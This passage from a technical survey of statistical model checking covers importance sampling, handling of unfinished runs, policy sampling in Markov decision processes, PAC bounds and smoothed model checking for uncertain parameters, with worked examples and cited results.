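In *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny (2012) obtain such a bound from a smaller model that an exhaustive checker can solve. A function maps each state s of the original model to a state of the smaller one, and u(s) is the exact failure probability from that smaller-model state. For every s, the average of u after one step of the original model from s must be at most u(s).

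The altered model multiplies the probability of each step from s to s′ by u(s′)/u(s), just as the ideal model does with the true failure probabilities in place of u. If the new probabilities out of s add up to less than 1, the run ends safely at s with the remaining probability. Every failing run then has the same known weight, u at the starting state, so the analyst can compute a sound interval as for the walk with its probabilities swapped. That walk is an example of this construction, with u(i) = 2ⁱ⁻²⁰.

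Barbot and colleagues prove the condition by coupling, because checking it for every state of a huge model is the work that simulation is meant to avoid. They run two copies of the smaller model together from different states, so that whenever one copy fails, the other has failed too. This shows that one starting state is at least as likely to lead to failure as another, without computing either probability. They constructed these proofs by hand.

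One of their examples has two queues in series, and failure occurs when the total number of customers reaches a limit before the system empties. The smaller model keeps customers in the first queue once the second is long, which makes failure more likely. With a limit of 5,000 customers and 25 million states, about 70 minutes of computing gave an estimate of 7.1 × 10⁻¹³⁰ with an interval 1.2 × 10⁻¹³⁰ wide. Exhaustive checking of the full model had not finished after 12 hours.

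If u at the start is much larger than p, failure is rare in the altered model too, and the method needs many runs. This happened when failure meant that the second queue filled up before the first, and Barbot and colleagues found no smaller model that avoided the problem. The interval stays valid in such cases, but if the condition on u fails at some state, the weights no longer have an upper bound and the guarantee is lost. Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny extended the method to continuous time and to requirements with time limits in *Importance Sampling for Model Checking of Continuous Time Markov Chains*.

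### Independent replications

An analyst can also repeat the whole procedure with fresh random numbers and compute the error from the spread of the results. This accounts for shared histories in splitting, because runs from different replications have no common ancestors. Repetition reveals a missed route to failure only if some replications sample that route. In the example with modes A and B, there is a 37% chance that all ten replications miss mode B. In the example with two tails, practically all replications produce roughly the same wrong value.

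Replications of an unbiased method do give a valid lower limit on p. The estimates can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality each one exceeds 20p with probability at most 5%. With five replications, the smallest estimate exceeds 1.82p with probability at most 5%, so dividing it by 1.82 gives a 95% lower confidence limit on p. No similar argument gives an upper limit, because an unbiased estimate can be too low almost every time.

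### Hypothesis tests on weighted runs

The standard tests of whether p is below a threshold assume that each run gives 0 or 1. Reijsbergen and colleagues examined which of these tests still work when runs carry weights.

| Test | Valid with weighted runs? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential probability ratio | No | needs the full distribution of outcomes under each hypothesis |
| Darling–Robbins | No | its theorem concerns whole distributions, not just means |
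| Normal tests planned in advance | No | need the variance at the threshold, which p no longer determines |
| Chow–Robbins | Approximately | estimates the variance while sampling |
| Hoeffding and Azuma | If weights are bounded | need only the range of outcomes |

In Azuma's test, as in Darling and Robbins's, the analyst draws runs until the result is conclusive. The betting sequences of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also work with bounded weights if the analyst first divides each outcome by M.

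For unbounded weights, only the Chow–Robbins test remains. It would fail in both worked examples above, as the normal intervals did. Practitioners already accept those intervals, and Reijsbergen and colleagues argue that the test is no more dangerous, but that does not make it safe.

When every failing run has the same weight, all the tests in the table can be used again. In the walk with its probabilities swapped, the altered failure probability is below 0.524 if and only if p is below one in a million. The true value of this altered probability is almost exactly 0.5. With 5% error limits and an indifference region from 0.5 to 0.524, the sequential probability ratio test takes about 2,200 runs on average, compared with 2.4 billion for the original walk.

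## Properties with no time limit and runs that never end

Every interval so far depends on each run reaching a verdict, which runs of the walk always do. But a run of a reactor controller has no natural end, and the requirement that the reactor never overheats has no time limit. A run can violate this requirement at any moment, but the analyst may never be able to call it safe.

### What a finite run leaves open

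Suppose a model stays in its starting state with probability 1 − q at each step and otherwise fails. The probability p that it eventually fails is 0 if q = 0 and 1 for any larger q. If q is one in a billion, a run of a million steps contains no failure with probability 99.9%, so the simulation looks almost the same as it would if q were 0. Longer runs don't solve the problem, because q could be smaller still.

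In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) applied the same argument to programs that learn by trial and error which actions in an unknown system are most likely to satisfy a temporal formula. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal result after finitely many interactions, unless some fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula holds. For any other formula, a guarantee requires some knowledge of the system in advance.

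### Counting the unfinished runs

The simplest sound method requires only a simulator that recognises failures and safe endings. A safe ending is a state from which failure is impossible, such as position 0 in the walk. The analyst stops any run still going after T steps and counts F failures and U unfinished runs; the rest ended safely.

If all the runs continued forever, the number that eventually failed, K, would be between F and F + U. The Clopper–Pearson interval for K failures would contain p with probability at least 1 − δ. Both limits of that interval rise with the number of failures, so the interval from the lower limit for F failures to the upper limit for F + U failures contains the interval for K, and therefore also contains p with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds even if the analyst extends some runs after seeing how they develop, as long as the number of runs doesn't depend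 on the results.

Suppose 3 of 10,000 runs fail and 40 are unfinished. The 95% interval is 0.00006 to 0.0058. A hundred times as many runs with the same proportions would only narrow it to 0.00027 to 0.0044. Most of the remaining width comes from the unfinished runs, so the analyst has to make the runs longer to narrow it much further.

In the walk, about one run in 48,000 is unfinished after 100 steps, so with a cap of 100 steps the upper limit on p would stay about 23 times too high even with unlimited runs. After 200 steps, the unfinished share is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, less than 2% of p. Raising the cap to 200 takes almost no extra computation because so few runs continue past 100 steps.

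### The bias from discarding unfinished runs

Leaving unfinished runs out of the calculation can bias the estimate, even if there are few of them. In the walk, only 0.6% of runs are unfinished after 30 steps, but failing runs take 51 steps on average, and 92% of them take more than 30. If the unfinished runs are discarded, the estimate settles at about 7.6 × 10⁻⁸, less than a twelfth of p. The estimate can also be too low in any other system where damage builds up slowly. If safe endings take longer than failures, the estimate is too high instead.

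A deadline on computing time causes a similar bias. *Bias Properties of Budget Constrained Monte Carlo Simulations* (Glynn and Heidelberger, 1990) analyses a processor that completes runs one after another until a time limit t. Long runs are more likely to be cut off, so short ones are overrepresented among the completed runs. The bias shrinks faster than 1/t, so a long simulation on one processor has little bias.

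The problem is more serious if many processors work in parallel and each has time for only a few runs, because adding processors doesn't reduce the bias. Glynn and Heidelberger showed in *Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint* (1991) that unless run length has an upper limit, at least some processors must continue past the deadline to ensure that the estimate converges to the true value. *Statistical Analysis of Simulation Output from Parallel Computing* (2017) notes that this may be impractical on commercial cloud services. In that case, the analyst can count the interrupted runs as unfinished and use the wider interval.

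### Programs with loops and infinite models

A probabilistic program with a loop may never stop. For some programs, an analysis without sampling can bound the probability that a run fails and the probability that it is left unfinished. Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani (2013), in *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs*, choose a finite number of paths through the program and compute bounds for each, then add a bound on the total probability of all other paths. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) cuts each loop off after a fixed number of passes and computes the leftover probability. Allowing more passes tightens the bounds.

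If a program can run forever, the analyst must also decide whether the failure probability covers all runs or only those that stop. Suppose a program runs forever with probability 50%, fails with probability 10% and ends safely with probability 40%. Its failure probability is 10% among all runs but 20% among runs that stop. Simulation can't show which unfinished runs would stop later, but the bounds calculated from the shares of failed and unfinished runs hold for both probabilities. The failure probability among runs that stop is lowest if every unfinished run would end safely and highest if every one would fail.

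In models with infinitely many states, the share of unfinished runs may not approach zero. One example is a random walk with no upper limit that starts at 1, steps up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, and fails when it reaches 0. It fails with probability 1/2 and otherwise grows without bound. Failure remains possible from every position, so no run can end safely. As the cap T grows, the failed and unfinished shares both approach 1/2, so the lower bound on p approaches 1/2 and the upper bound approaches 1.

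*Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad, 2024) proves that the runs of a simulation all end with probability 1 if and only if the chain is decisive. A chain is decisive if, with probability 1, a run reaches either a failure or a state from which failure is impossible. Every finite chain is decisive. Even in a decisive chain, runs can have an infinite average length. For example, a walk with no upper limit that steps up or down with equal probability reaches 0 with probability 1, but the average time it takes is infinite.

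Importance sampling can make a non-decisive chain decisive. In the climbing walk, the analyst can swap the two probabilities so the altered walk always reaches 0. Each run takes one more step down than up, so its weight is 1/2, and a single run gives the exact answer. For more complicated models, Barbot and colleagues derive the alteration from a simpler model, as in the coupling method, so the confidence interval is valid. In their experiments, simulation was generally several orders of magnitude faster than an exhaustive method that bounds p with certainty.

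### Stopping runs at random

In 2005, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha proposed an early method for properties without a time limit, in which the simulator stops the run with a small fixed probability at every step. *A bounded statistical approach for model checking of unbounded until properties* (2010) points out that the method requires a parameter that users are unlikely to set correctly and is valid only for models without loops. If such a model is finite, every run ends even without the random stopping.

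*Statistical verification of probabilistic properties with unbounded until* (Younes, Clarke and Zuliani, 2010) offers two alternatives. One searches the graph of possible transitions for all states from which failure is impossible, and the simulator ends a run when it reaches one of them. The search doesn't require solving any equations, but it can be as hard as exhaustive checking.

Their other method stops runs at random and corrects for it. If the simulator stops a run with probability r at each step, a run that would fail at step k reaches that step with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. The simulator gives it weight 1/(1 − r)ᵏ, which makes the estimate unbiased. Barbot and colleagues point out that this is a form of importance sampling. The weights generally have no upper limit, so the usual confidence interval has no guaranteed coverage.

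The variance depends on the sum of P(failure at step k)/(1 − r)ᵏ over all k. In the walk, the probability of failing at step k eventually falls by about 7% per step, so the variance is infinite if r is above about 0.07. In general, the highest safe value of r depends on the chain's second-largest eigenvalue, which measures how slowly the effect of the starting state fades. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) states that finding this eigenvalue is as hard as the original problem.

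### Recognising a set of states with no exit

Daca and colleagues need only a lower bound on the chain's positive transition probabilities, which an analyst can often read from the text of the model. Their method looks for inescapable sets. An inescapable set is a group of states that a run can never leave once it enters, and within which it can get from any state to any other. In a finite Markov chain, a run enters an inescapable set with probability 1. If the set contains no failure state, the run cannot fail after entering it.

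Suppose a run keeps revisiting the same states, and the analyst wants to know whether this set has an exit. If it does, at least one of its states has a transition that leads out. Let p_min be the lower bound on the transition probabilities. The run takes this exit with probability at least p_min each time it leaves that state. The probability that it misses the exit k times in a row is therefore at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. The analyst doesn't know which state might have the exit, so the run must leave every state in the set at least k times. To keep the chance of error at or below δ,

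k ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p_min).

For p_min = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives 13.82/0.01005, or 1,375 visits per state.

A run may pass through many sets that look inescapable before it enters one that is, and each is another chance of error. Daca and colleagues therefore allow an error of δ/2 for the first candidate set, δ/4 for the next, and so on, which keeps the total from exceeding δ. In the example, the first candidate needs 1,444 visits per state, and each later one needs about 69 more than the one before. Visits count only after the set becomes a candidate.

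An error here means the simulator classifies a run as safe when it could still fail. The probability of a reported failure is therefore between p − δ and p, and the analyst must add δ to the upper limit on p. If the standard allows a failure probability of one in a million, δ = 10⁻⁶ would equal that entire amount. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁸ raises the basic requirement only from 1,375 to 1,833 visits.

The smallest transition probability has a much larger effect on the number of visits required. If one component breaks down with probability one in a million per step, δ = 10⁻⁸ requires about 18 million visits per state. Models of rare failures often contain probabilities this small. If the model contains a transition less likely than the assumed p_min, the guarantee does not hold.

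Daca and colleagues compared their method with the two methods by Younes and colleagues and with PRISM's exhaustive checker. The table gives times in seconds for some of the models, with a limit of 15 minutes.

| Model | States | Detecting inescapable sets | Random stopping | Searching the graph first | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth | 569,000 | 3.8 | 50 | 284 | 261 |
| Crowds (anonymity protocol) | 68 million | 5.6 | 340 | 4.0 | timed out |
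| Contract signing | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 31 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Chains ending in rings of 500 states | 6,002 | 431 | 219 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Small chain that is slow to leave | 39 | timed out | timed out | 75 | 2.0 |

In the Bluetooth, Crowds and contract-signing models, every inescapable set is a single state, so the simulator detects it quickly however large the model is. In the ring model, a run must visit all 500 states many times, and the average run takes about 178,000 steps. A slightly smaller version of the slow chain, with only 37 states, takes 141,000 steps per run. The random-stopping times are for a stopping probability of one in 10,000. With a probability of one in 1,000, random stopping gave a wrong answer for a 41-state version of the slow chain.

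These tests used an indifference region of 0.01 on either side of the threshold, and the new method needed at most about 1,300 runs. The comparison therefore measures how quickly each method can end a run, not how well it works for rare failures.

The method also works for requirements such as "every request eventually gets a reply". An automaton, a small machine that tracks the requirement, runs alongside the model. The verdict depends on which set of inescapable states the combined system enters. The simulator must visit every state in that set before it can judge the run, so it can't stop early at a failure state, and it can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a run.

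Budde and colleagues point out that detecting these sets requires storing the states a run has visited, possibly every state in the model. Simulation then loses the advantage of needing very little memory. They instead assume that every inescapable set without a failure state consists of a single state, which is true of most verification models. The simulator then only has to check whether the current state can lead to any other state.

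### Long-run averages

For a system that never ends, the analyst may want a long-run average, such as the fraction of time a plant is out of service. If the model keeps returning to some state, each return begins a new cycle that is independent of the earlier ones. Regenerative simulation uses these cycles to estimate the long-run average, which equals the mean downtime or number of failures per cycle divided by the mean cycle length. If the walk restarts at 1 whenever it ends, a cycle fails with probability 9.54 × 10⁻⁷ and takes three steps on average, so there is one failure about every 3.1 million steps. When both means must be estimated, the usual interval for their ratio relies on the normal approximation and has the same weakness for rare failures as before.

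Perfect simulation draws states exactly from the long-run distribution. In its standard form, copies of the model start from every possible state at some time in the past and all use the same random numbers. If the copies have merged by the present, their common state doesn't depend on where they started and is an exact draw. If they haven't, the simulator starts them earlier and reuses the old random numbers for the later steps. In each draw, the plant is either in or out of service, so the analyst can use a Clopper–Pearson interval. El Rabih and Pekergin brought perfect simulation to statistical model checking in 2009. The technique requires an ergodic chain, one that settles into the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts.

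The algorithm of Daca and colleagues can also handle chains with several inescapable sets. Once a run enters one, the algorithm estimates every transition probability inside it and computes the long-run average from the estimates. The guarantee requires very precise estimates. For a set of just two states with p_min = 0.01, their settings require about 96 million visits to each state. The algorithm timed out on a model of two queues that PRISM's exhaustive checker solved in about three minutes.

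## Models with unresolved choices

The models so far assign a probability to everything that can happen. Many systems also involve choices that nobody can assign probabilities to: what an attacker tries next, what a user does, or how an unfinished controller will behave once it is designed. A model with such choices has no single failure probability for a simulation to estimate.

### A range of failure probabilities

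A Markov decision process is a Markov chain with choices added. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over the next states. The model is called nondeterministic because it doesn't specify how likely each action is. A policy is a rule for choosing an action whenever there is a choice. Under a fixed policy, the model becomes an ordinary Markov chain, so its failure probability depends on the policy and lies between the minimum and maximum over all policies.

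A safety claim has to cover the maximum failure probability, because an attacker may look for the worst policy and engineers may build it by accident. The minimum is the failure probability the system could achieve under the best controller.

In *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events*, Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2020) describe a database system whose only repairman must decide which broken part to fix first. In the version with the most spare parts, the failure probability was about 7 × 10⁻⁹ under the best of 20 repair policies and 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ under the worst.

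In a finite model, the policy most likely to cause an eventual failure can be memoryless, meaning that it chooses each action from the current state alone. Memory can help a policy cause other kinds of failure. For example, if failure means that an alarm sounds at the next step and then stays silent, the worst policy first picks the action most likely to trigger the alarm. If the system returns to the same state, the policy picks the action least likely to trigger it.

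### Settling the choices at random

When a model leaves a choice between actions open, a simulator has to pick one to continue the run, and many tools pick at random with equal probabilities. Budde and colleagues name PRISM and UPPAAL SMC as examples. The result applies only to this random policy, whose failure probability can be anywhere between the minimum and maximum over all policies.

Suppose an operator chooses one of three actions at every position of the walk. Action A moves the walk up with probability 98%, while B and C each move it up with probability 1%. If a tool picks among them at random, the probability of a step up is (0.98 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3 = 1/3. The tool therefore simulates the original walk and estimates a failure probability of about one in a million. But the walk reaches 20 before 0 with probability 98% if the operator always chooses A, and with probability 10⁻³⁸ if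 the operator always chooses B.

More runs would only narrow the interval around one in a million. That interval is valid for the policy used in the simulation, but operators don't have to follow that policy.

### Storing a policy as a number

To find bad policies, an analyst can simulate many different ones. Storing each policy as a table of the action for every state would take too much memory in a large model. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) instead represents each policy by a single whole number. When a run reaches a state with k actions, the simulator combines the policy's number with the description of the state and hashes the two into a seemingly random number, which determines the action it takes.

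The same policy number and state always give the same action, so the analyst can simulate one policy thousands of times with fresh random numbers for the probabilistic steps. A different policy number gives an unrelated set of choices. For policies with memory, the hash covers all the states visited so far. The simulator computes each hash from the previous one and the new state, so it doesn't have to store the history.

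The analyst draws many policy numbers at random, estimates the failure probability under each policy, and looks for the highest. The walk with three actions has 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, memoryless policies. About 0.4% of them fail with probability above one half, because choosing B or C at an occasional higher position often only delays the climb. A random sample of 800 policies therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one such policy.

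### Moving the runs to the worst policies

Simulating every policy equally often wastes most of the runs on policies that are clearly not the worst. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, divide the work into rounds with a fixed number of runs each. With 100,000 runs per round, the method works as follows:

1. Simulate about 317 random policies 317 times each, and note the highest estimated failure probability.
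2. If that estimate is 10%, for example, draw 10,000 new policies and simulate each 10 times. This is just enough for a policy that bad to fail about once. Keep every policy that fails at least once.
3. Spread the next 100,000 runs over the remaining policies and discard the half with the lowest estimates. Repeat until the estimates are accurate enough.

On a model of a wireless network, this took 1.2 million runs to estimate one maximum or minimum to within 0.01, whereas simulating 4,000 policies equally often had taken 270 million.

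The search becomes much harder if failure is rare even under the worst policies. Let g be the share of policies that are near the worst, and p their failure probability. With M policies and N runs of each, the probability of seeing a failure under a near-worst policy is

[1 − (1 − g)ᴹ] · [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ].

If g is one in a thousand and p is one in a million, reaching a 90% chance takes about 3,000 policies with 3 million runs each, or 9 billion in total. The simulator `modes` can reduce this number by applying splitting to each policy, as Budde and colleagues did for the database.

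### Correcting for many policies

The highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a failure probability of 1%, and the analyst simulates each 100 times. There is a 97% chance that at least one policy fails five or more times, which makes the highest estimate at least five times the true value. Legay and colleagues point out that without a correction, the highest estimate approaches 1 as the number of policies grows, whatever the true maximum is.

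The Šidák correction keeps the total probability of error at δ over M policies by giving each policy a confidence level of (1 − δ)^(1/M). It applies when each policy has its own independent runs. The Bonferroni correction allows each policy an error probability of δ/M, which is slightly stricter but doesn't need independence. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) because they estimate several quantities from the same runs.

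With either correction, the number of runs per policy grows slowly as policies are added, because it depends on the logarithm of the error probability. For 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, the Okamoto bound requires 18,445 runs for one policy and about 58,000 for each of 3,000 policies.

The analyst can avoid the correction by using the first runs only to select a policy, then estimating that policy's failure probability from fresh runs. The final interval applies to one policy, and the runs used to compute it did not influence the selection.

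### Why the maximum may be higher

If the lower confidence limit on some policy's failure probability is above the safety threshold, the system is unsafe, because the maximum over all policies is at least as high as that policy's probability. But if every sampled policy looks safe, a worse one may still exist, so sampling policies can't prove that the system is safe.

If one policy in a thousand is near the worst, a sample of about 3,000 random policies has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the analyst doesn't know this share, and finding it would essentially mean solving the original problem. If failure requires one particular action out of two in each of 30 states, only about one policy in a billion causes it. With 40 such states, `modes` may be unable to represent a policy that causes failure, because it identifies policies by 32-bit numbers. These numbers represent at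 most 4.3 billion policies, and the chance that any of them makes all 40 choices required for failure is about 0.4%.

A sample of 3,000 policies supports the weaker claim that, with 95% confidence, at most one policy in a thousand is worse than the worst in the sample. This offers little reassurance, because an attacker doesn't choose a policy at random.

Budde and colleagues tested policy sampling on a wireless protocol in which an adversary can drop messages on one link. The model was small enough to compute the true maximum probabilities exhaustively. The table gives the highest probabilities found for three events within four rounds of the protocol.

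| Event | True maximum | 100 policies | 1,000 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol fails | 0.472 | 0.363 | 0.383 |
| First station goes offline | 0.269 | 0.189 | 0.242 |
| Second station goes offline | 0.424 | 0.309 | 0.327 |

The statistical error was at most about 0.006 at 95% confidence, but this covers only the policy that the search found. The result for protocol failure with 1,000 policies was too low by about 16 times that amount.

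The method works well on other models. The 2014 smart-sampling paper estimated two minimum probabilities as 0.496 and 0.745 in a model with 5 × 10¹⁶ states. The true values are 0.5 and 0.75. In stochastic automata, a policy can also depend on the time left on the timers. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (2017) describes tests with 10,000 sampled policies per model. In most cases, some of these policies matched the known optimum to within statistical error, but in some models optimal policies were very rare.

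### Computing an upper bound on the maximum

A safety claim needs an upper bound on the maximum, and this requires information about every action that could matter. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, developed a method that obtains such a bound even if the transition probabilities are unknown. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The method has four parts:

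1. During the runs, count how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and compute confidence intervals for the transition probabilities.
2. Give every state a lower and an upper bound on its maximum failure probability, starting from 0 and 1. For failure states both bounds are 1.
3. Update the bounds repeatedly. For the upper bound, average the next states' upper bounds for each action, using the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow, and take the highest result over all actions. For the lower bound, use the most favourable probabilities.
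4. Choose actions in further runs that currently look most dangerous, and stop when the two bounds for the starting state are close enough.

The third part needs a correction if a policy can keep the system within a set of states forever. The upper bounds in that set can all remain at 1 because each is computed from the others. The algorithm looks for such sets and lowers their bounds to the highest upper bound among the actions that lead out.

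The method of Ashok and colleagues, like that of Daca and colleagues, needs a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities, unless the analyst knows how many possible next states each action has. An earlier method with similar guarantees could need more steps than a computer could simulate in the age of the universe, even for a system with 12 states. Ashok's method often gave reasonably precise results within minutes.

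Their method stores counts for the states and actions it visits, so with S states and A actions per state, its memory can grow in proportion to S² · A, or to S · A if each action has only a few possible next states. Policy sampling needs almost no memory beyond the current state. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, methods that learn the transition probabilities often solve models with tens of thousands of transitions. They also showed how to get narrower intervals for these probabilities from the same data.

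Showing that a failure is rare still takes many simulations. Suppose an action in the starting state might lead straight to failure with an unknown probability, and the analyst divides an error probability of 5% equally among 1,000 pairs of states and actions. Showing that this action's failure probability is at most one in a million then takes about 9.9 million tries without a failure, compared with 3 million if the whole 5% were used for this action.

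### Keeping the guarantee when sampling in rounds

Most of these methods work in rounds. They collect runs, compute intervals for the transition probabilities, and calculate the bounds. If the bounds are too far apart, they start another round with more runs. In June 2026, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues pointed out in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that most earlier work uses the full error probability δ in every round. This is the same mistake as stopping when an ordinary interval looks good, and it invalidates the correctness proofs of six earlier papers. The practical damage may be small, since Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which the existing implementations reliably failed, because those use the very conservative Hoeffding bound.

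Ashok and colleagues avoided the mistake in their paper by giving each new round a smaller share of δ, but their published code had a bug in this step. Kueffner and colleagues instead divide δ among the state-action pairs and give each pair its own confidence sequence. Each pair's intervals then remain valid after every visit, so the algorithm can update its bounds without waiting for a round to end.

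For each action, their most efficient version tests complete distributions over the next states, using a variant of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method, instead of estimating each transition probability separately. The bounds come from the distributions that the test doesn't reject, so the error probability for an action doesn't have to be divided again among its possible next states.

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 16 models of moderate size. For each model, they divided the number of samples a method needed by the number the best method needed, and the method's score was the average of these ratios. The new test scored 1.3, and a corrected version of the 2019 method scored 50. Part of this gap comes from the older method's large batches, which start at around 100,000 runs. The best method that still worked in rounds scored 5.9, so the new test needed between a fifth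 and a quarter as many samples.

These guarantees assume that the analyst can observe the system's state and knows every action available in it. If the model omits a single action, such as an attack nobody thought of, the maximum probability of failure can appear to be almost 0 when it is actually 1.

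## Models whose parameters are uncertain

Most of the methods so far treat the probabilities in the model as exact. In practice, engineers estimate these numbers, the model's parameters, from records, experiments or expert opinion, and the probability of a rare failure can be extremely sensitive to them. If the walk steps up with probability u instead of 1/3, the same derivation as before gives

p(u) = (r − 1)/(r²⁰ − 1), where r = (1 − u)/u.

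Raising u from 1/3 to 0.4 increases the failure probability 158-fold, from 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Even raising u by one percentage point more than doubles the failure probability.

Suppose an engineer has records of 1,000 events at the plant, a third of them breakdowns. A 95% interval for u then runs from 0.304 to 0.363, and over that interval p ranges from 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 9.5 × 10⁻⁶. More simulation runs at u = 1/3 can't narrow this range. Reducing the relative standard error of p to 10% takes about 146,000 recorded events, even if the simulation has no error.

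### A curve from a few runs at each value

Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti (2014) introduced smoothed model checking in *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains*. It needs far fewer runs than repeating the whole simulation at many parameter values, because it uses the runs at each value to improve the estimates at nearby values. This works if the probability of satisfying the property changes smoothly with the parameters. They proved that it does for time-bounded properties of continuous-time Markov chains whose transition rates depend smoothly on the parameters and polynomially on the state. The likelihood of each run varies smoothly with the parameters, and whether a given run satisfies the property doesn't depend on them.

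The method represents the unknown curve by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. In the version they used, the correlation between the values at x and x′ is exp(−(x − x′)²/λ²). It is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for points much further apart than the length scale λ. The method has four steps:

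1. Choose a grid of parameter values, simulate a few runs at each, and count how many satisfy the property.
2. Write the unknown probability as Φ(g), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, and use a Gaussian process as the prior for g. This keeps the probability between 0 and 1.
3. Apply Bayes' theorem to the counts. The posterior has no exact formula, so an algorithm called expectation propagation approximates it.
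4. Compute an estimate and a 95% band for any parameter value, including values at which nobody ran a simulation.

One case study estimated the probability that an epidemic dies out between times 100 and 120. With 10 runs at each of 200 infection rates, the method's probability curve closely matched estimates from 5,000 runs per value. When the recovery rate varied too, the method took 1.5 seconds and plain simulation took about 13 minutes, and their results differed by 3.7% on average. But plain simulation used 500 times as many runs per value, which means that much of the time saved comes from accepting less precision.

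A simpler test with a known answer allows a fairer comparison. With five runs per parameter value, the curve was about as accurate as one from plain simulation with 20 runs per value. With ten runs per value, it was about as accurate as plain simulation with 34. The 95% bands missed the true value 11% of the time with one run per parameter value and 4.8% with ten.

The Gaussian process has the same length scale everywhere, which causes errors where the true curve is unusually steep. In one such region of the epidemic model, the method underestimated the probability.

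These case studies all involved common events, but rare failures are a bigger problem. Suppose u could be anywhere between 0.267 and 0.4, a range centred on 1/3. With 10 runs of the walk at each of 200 values in this range, there is a 97% chance that no run fails. The shape of the curve then comes almost entirely from the prior.

For the walk, importance sampling can produce the whole curve from one batch of runs. The analyst simulates a walk that steps up with probability 0.6, which makes a third of the runs fail, and then reweights the failing runs for each u. About 1,500 runs give a relative standard error of 10% or less everywhere in the range. The weights are bounded because u(1 − u) never exceeds 0.6 × 0.4 in this range.

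### More parameters, and what the bands mean

Expectation propagation inverts a matrix with one row for each simulated parameter value, so its computing time grows with the cube of the number of values. Models with many parameters need many values, so the original method becomes infeasible with more than four parameters. *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (Piho and Hillston, 2021) reduced the computation by summarising the data with a smaller set of points, but the curve can be much less accurate if the points are badly placed.

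In *Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking* (2022), Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues let the algorithm choose these points while it fits the curve. They use variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The algorithm processes the data in small batches, and they tested it with up to 20 parameters. They also tried replacing the Gaussian process with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights.

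The table shows results for a model of three proteins that pass on a signal. Each cell gives the typical error and the average width of the 95% band, both in percentage points.

| Parameters varied | Original method | Variational Gaussian process | Bayesian neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 / 5.9 | 2.0 / 4.6 | 1.8 / 10.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 / 34 | 2.3 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 12.1 |
| 4 | 10.6 / 68 | 2.4 / 3.0 | 2.7 / 15.0 |
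| 6 | infeasible | 1.9 / 2.8 | 1.6 / 8.7 |

The variational Gaussian process produces the narrowest bands, but they are often too narrow. On randomly generated models, its 95% bands overlapped the confidence interval from a much larger simulation at only about 60% of the parameter values tested. The neural network's wider bands overlapped it at about 95%.

None of these bands has guaranteed coverage, because they all depend on the prior and the approximate computation adds further error. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues therefore add a correction called conformal prediction. They set aside some parameter values (200 in their example) and divide the curve's error at each by the posterior standard deviation there. The half-width of the corrected band at a new value is the posterior standard deviation there multiplied by roughly the 95th percentile of these ratios.

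If the new parameter value comes from the same distribution, the corrected band has at least a 95% chance of containing the estimate that simulation at that value would give. This guarantee is an average over parameter values, so the band can still be wrong at the most dangerous ones. To cover the true probability instead of a simulated estimate, the band must be about 0.06 wider with 500 runs per value, which is far too wide for rare failures.

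### The scenario approach

With a probability distribution for the parameters, an engineer can ask how likely the real values are to violate the requirement. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) uses the scenario approach to answer this. The approach is an optimisation technique that replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the method and corrects an error in its bounds.

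In the simplest form, the analyst draws N parameter values from the distribution, computes the failure probability for each with an exhaustive checker, and notes the highest result. At confidence level 1 − δ, a fresh parameter value gives a failure probability no higher than this with probability at least

δ^(1/N).

After drawing 100 parameter values, the analyst can be 99% confident that a fresh value's result will exceed the highest one seen with probability at most 4.5%, because 0.01^(1/100) is about 0.955. This is the zero-failure bound with parameter values in place of runs. The analyst may choose the threshold after seeing the results, just as the largest outcome in a sample can serve as an upper limit on a quantile. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on how many states or parameters the model has.

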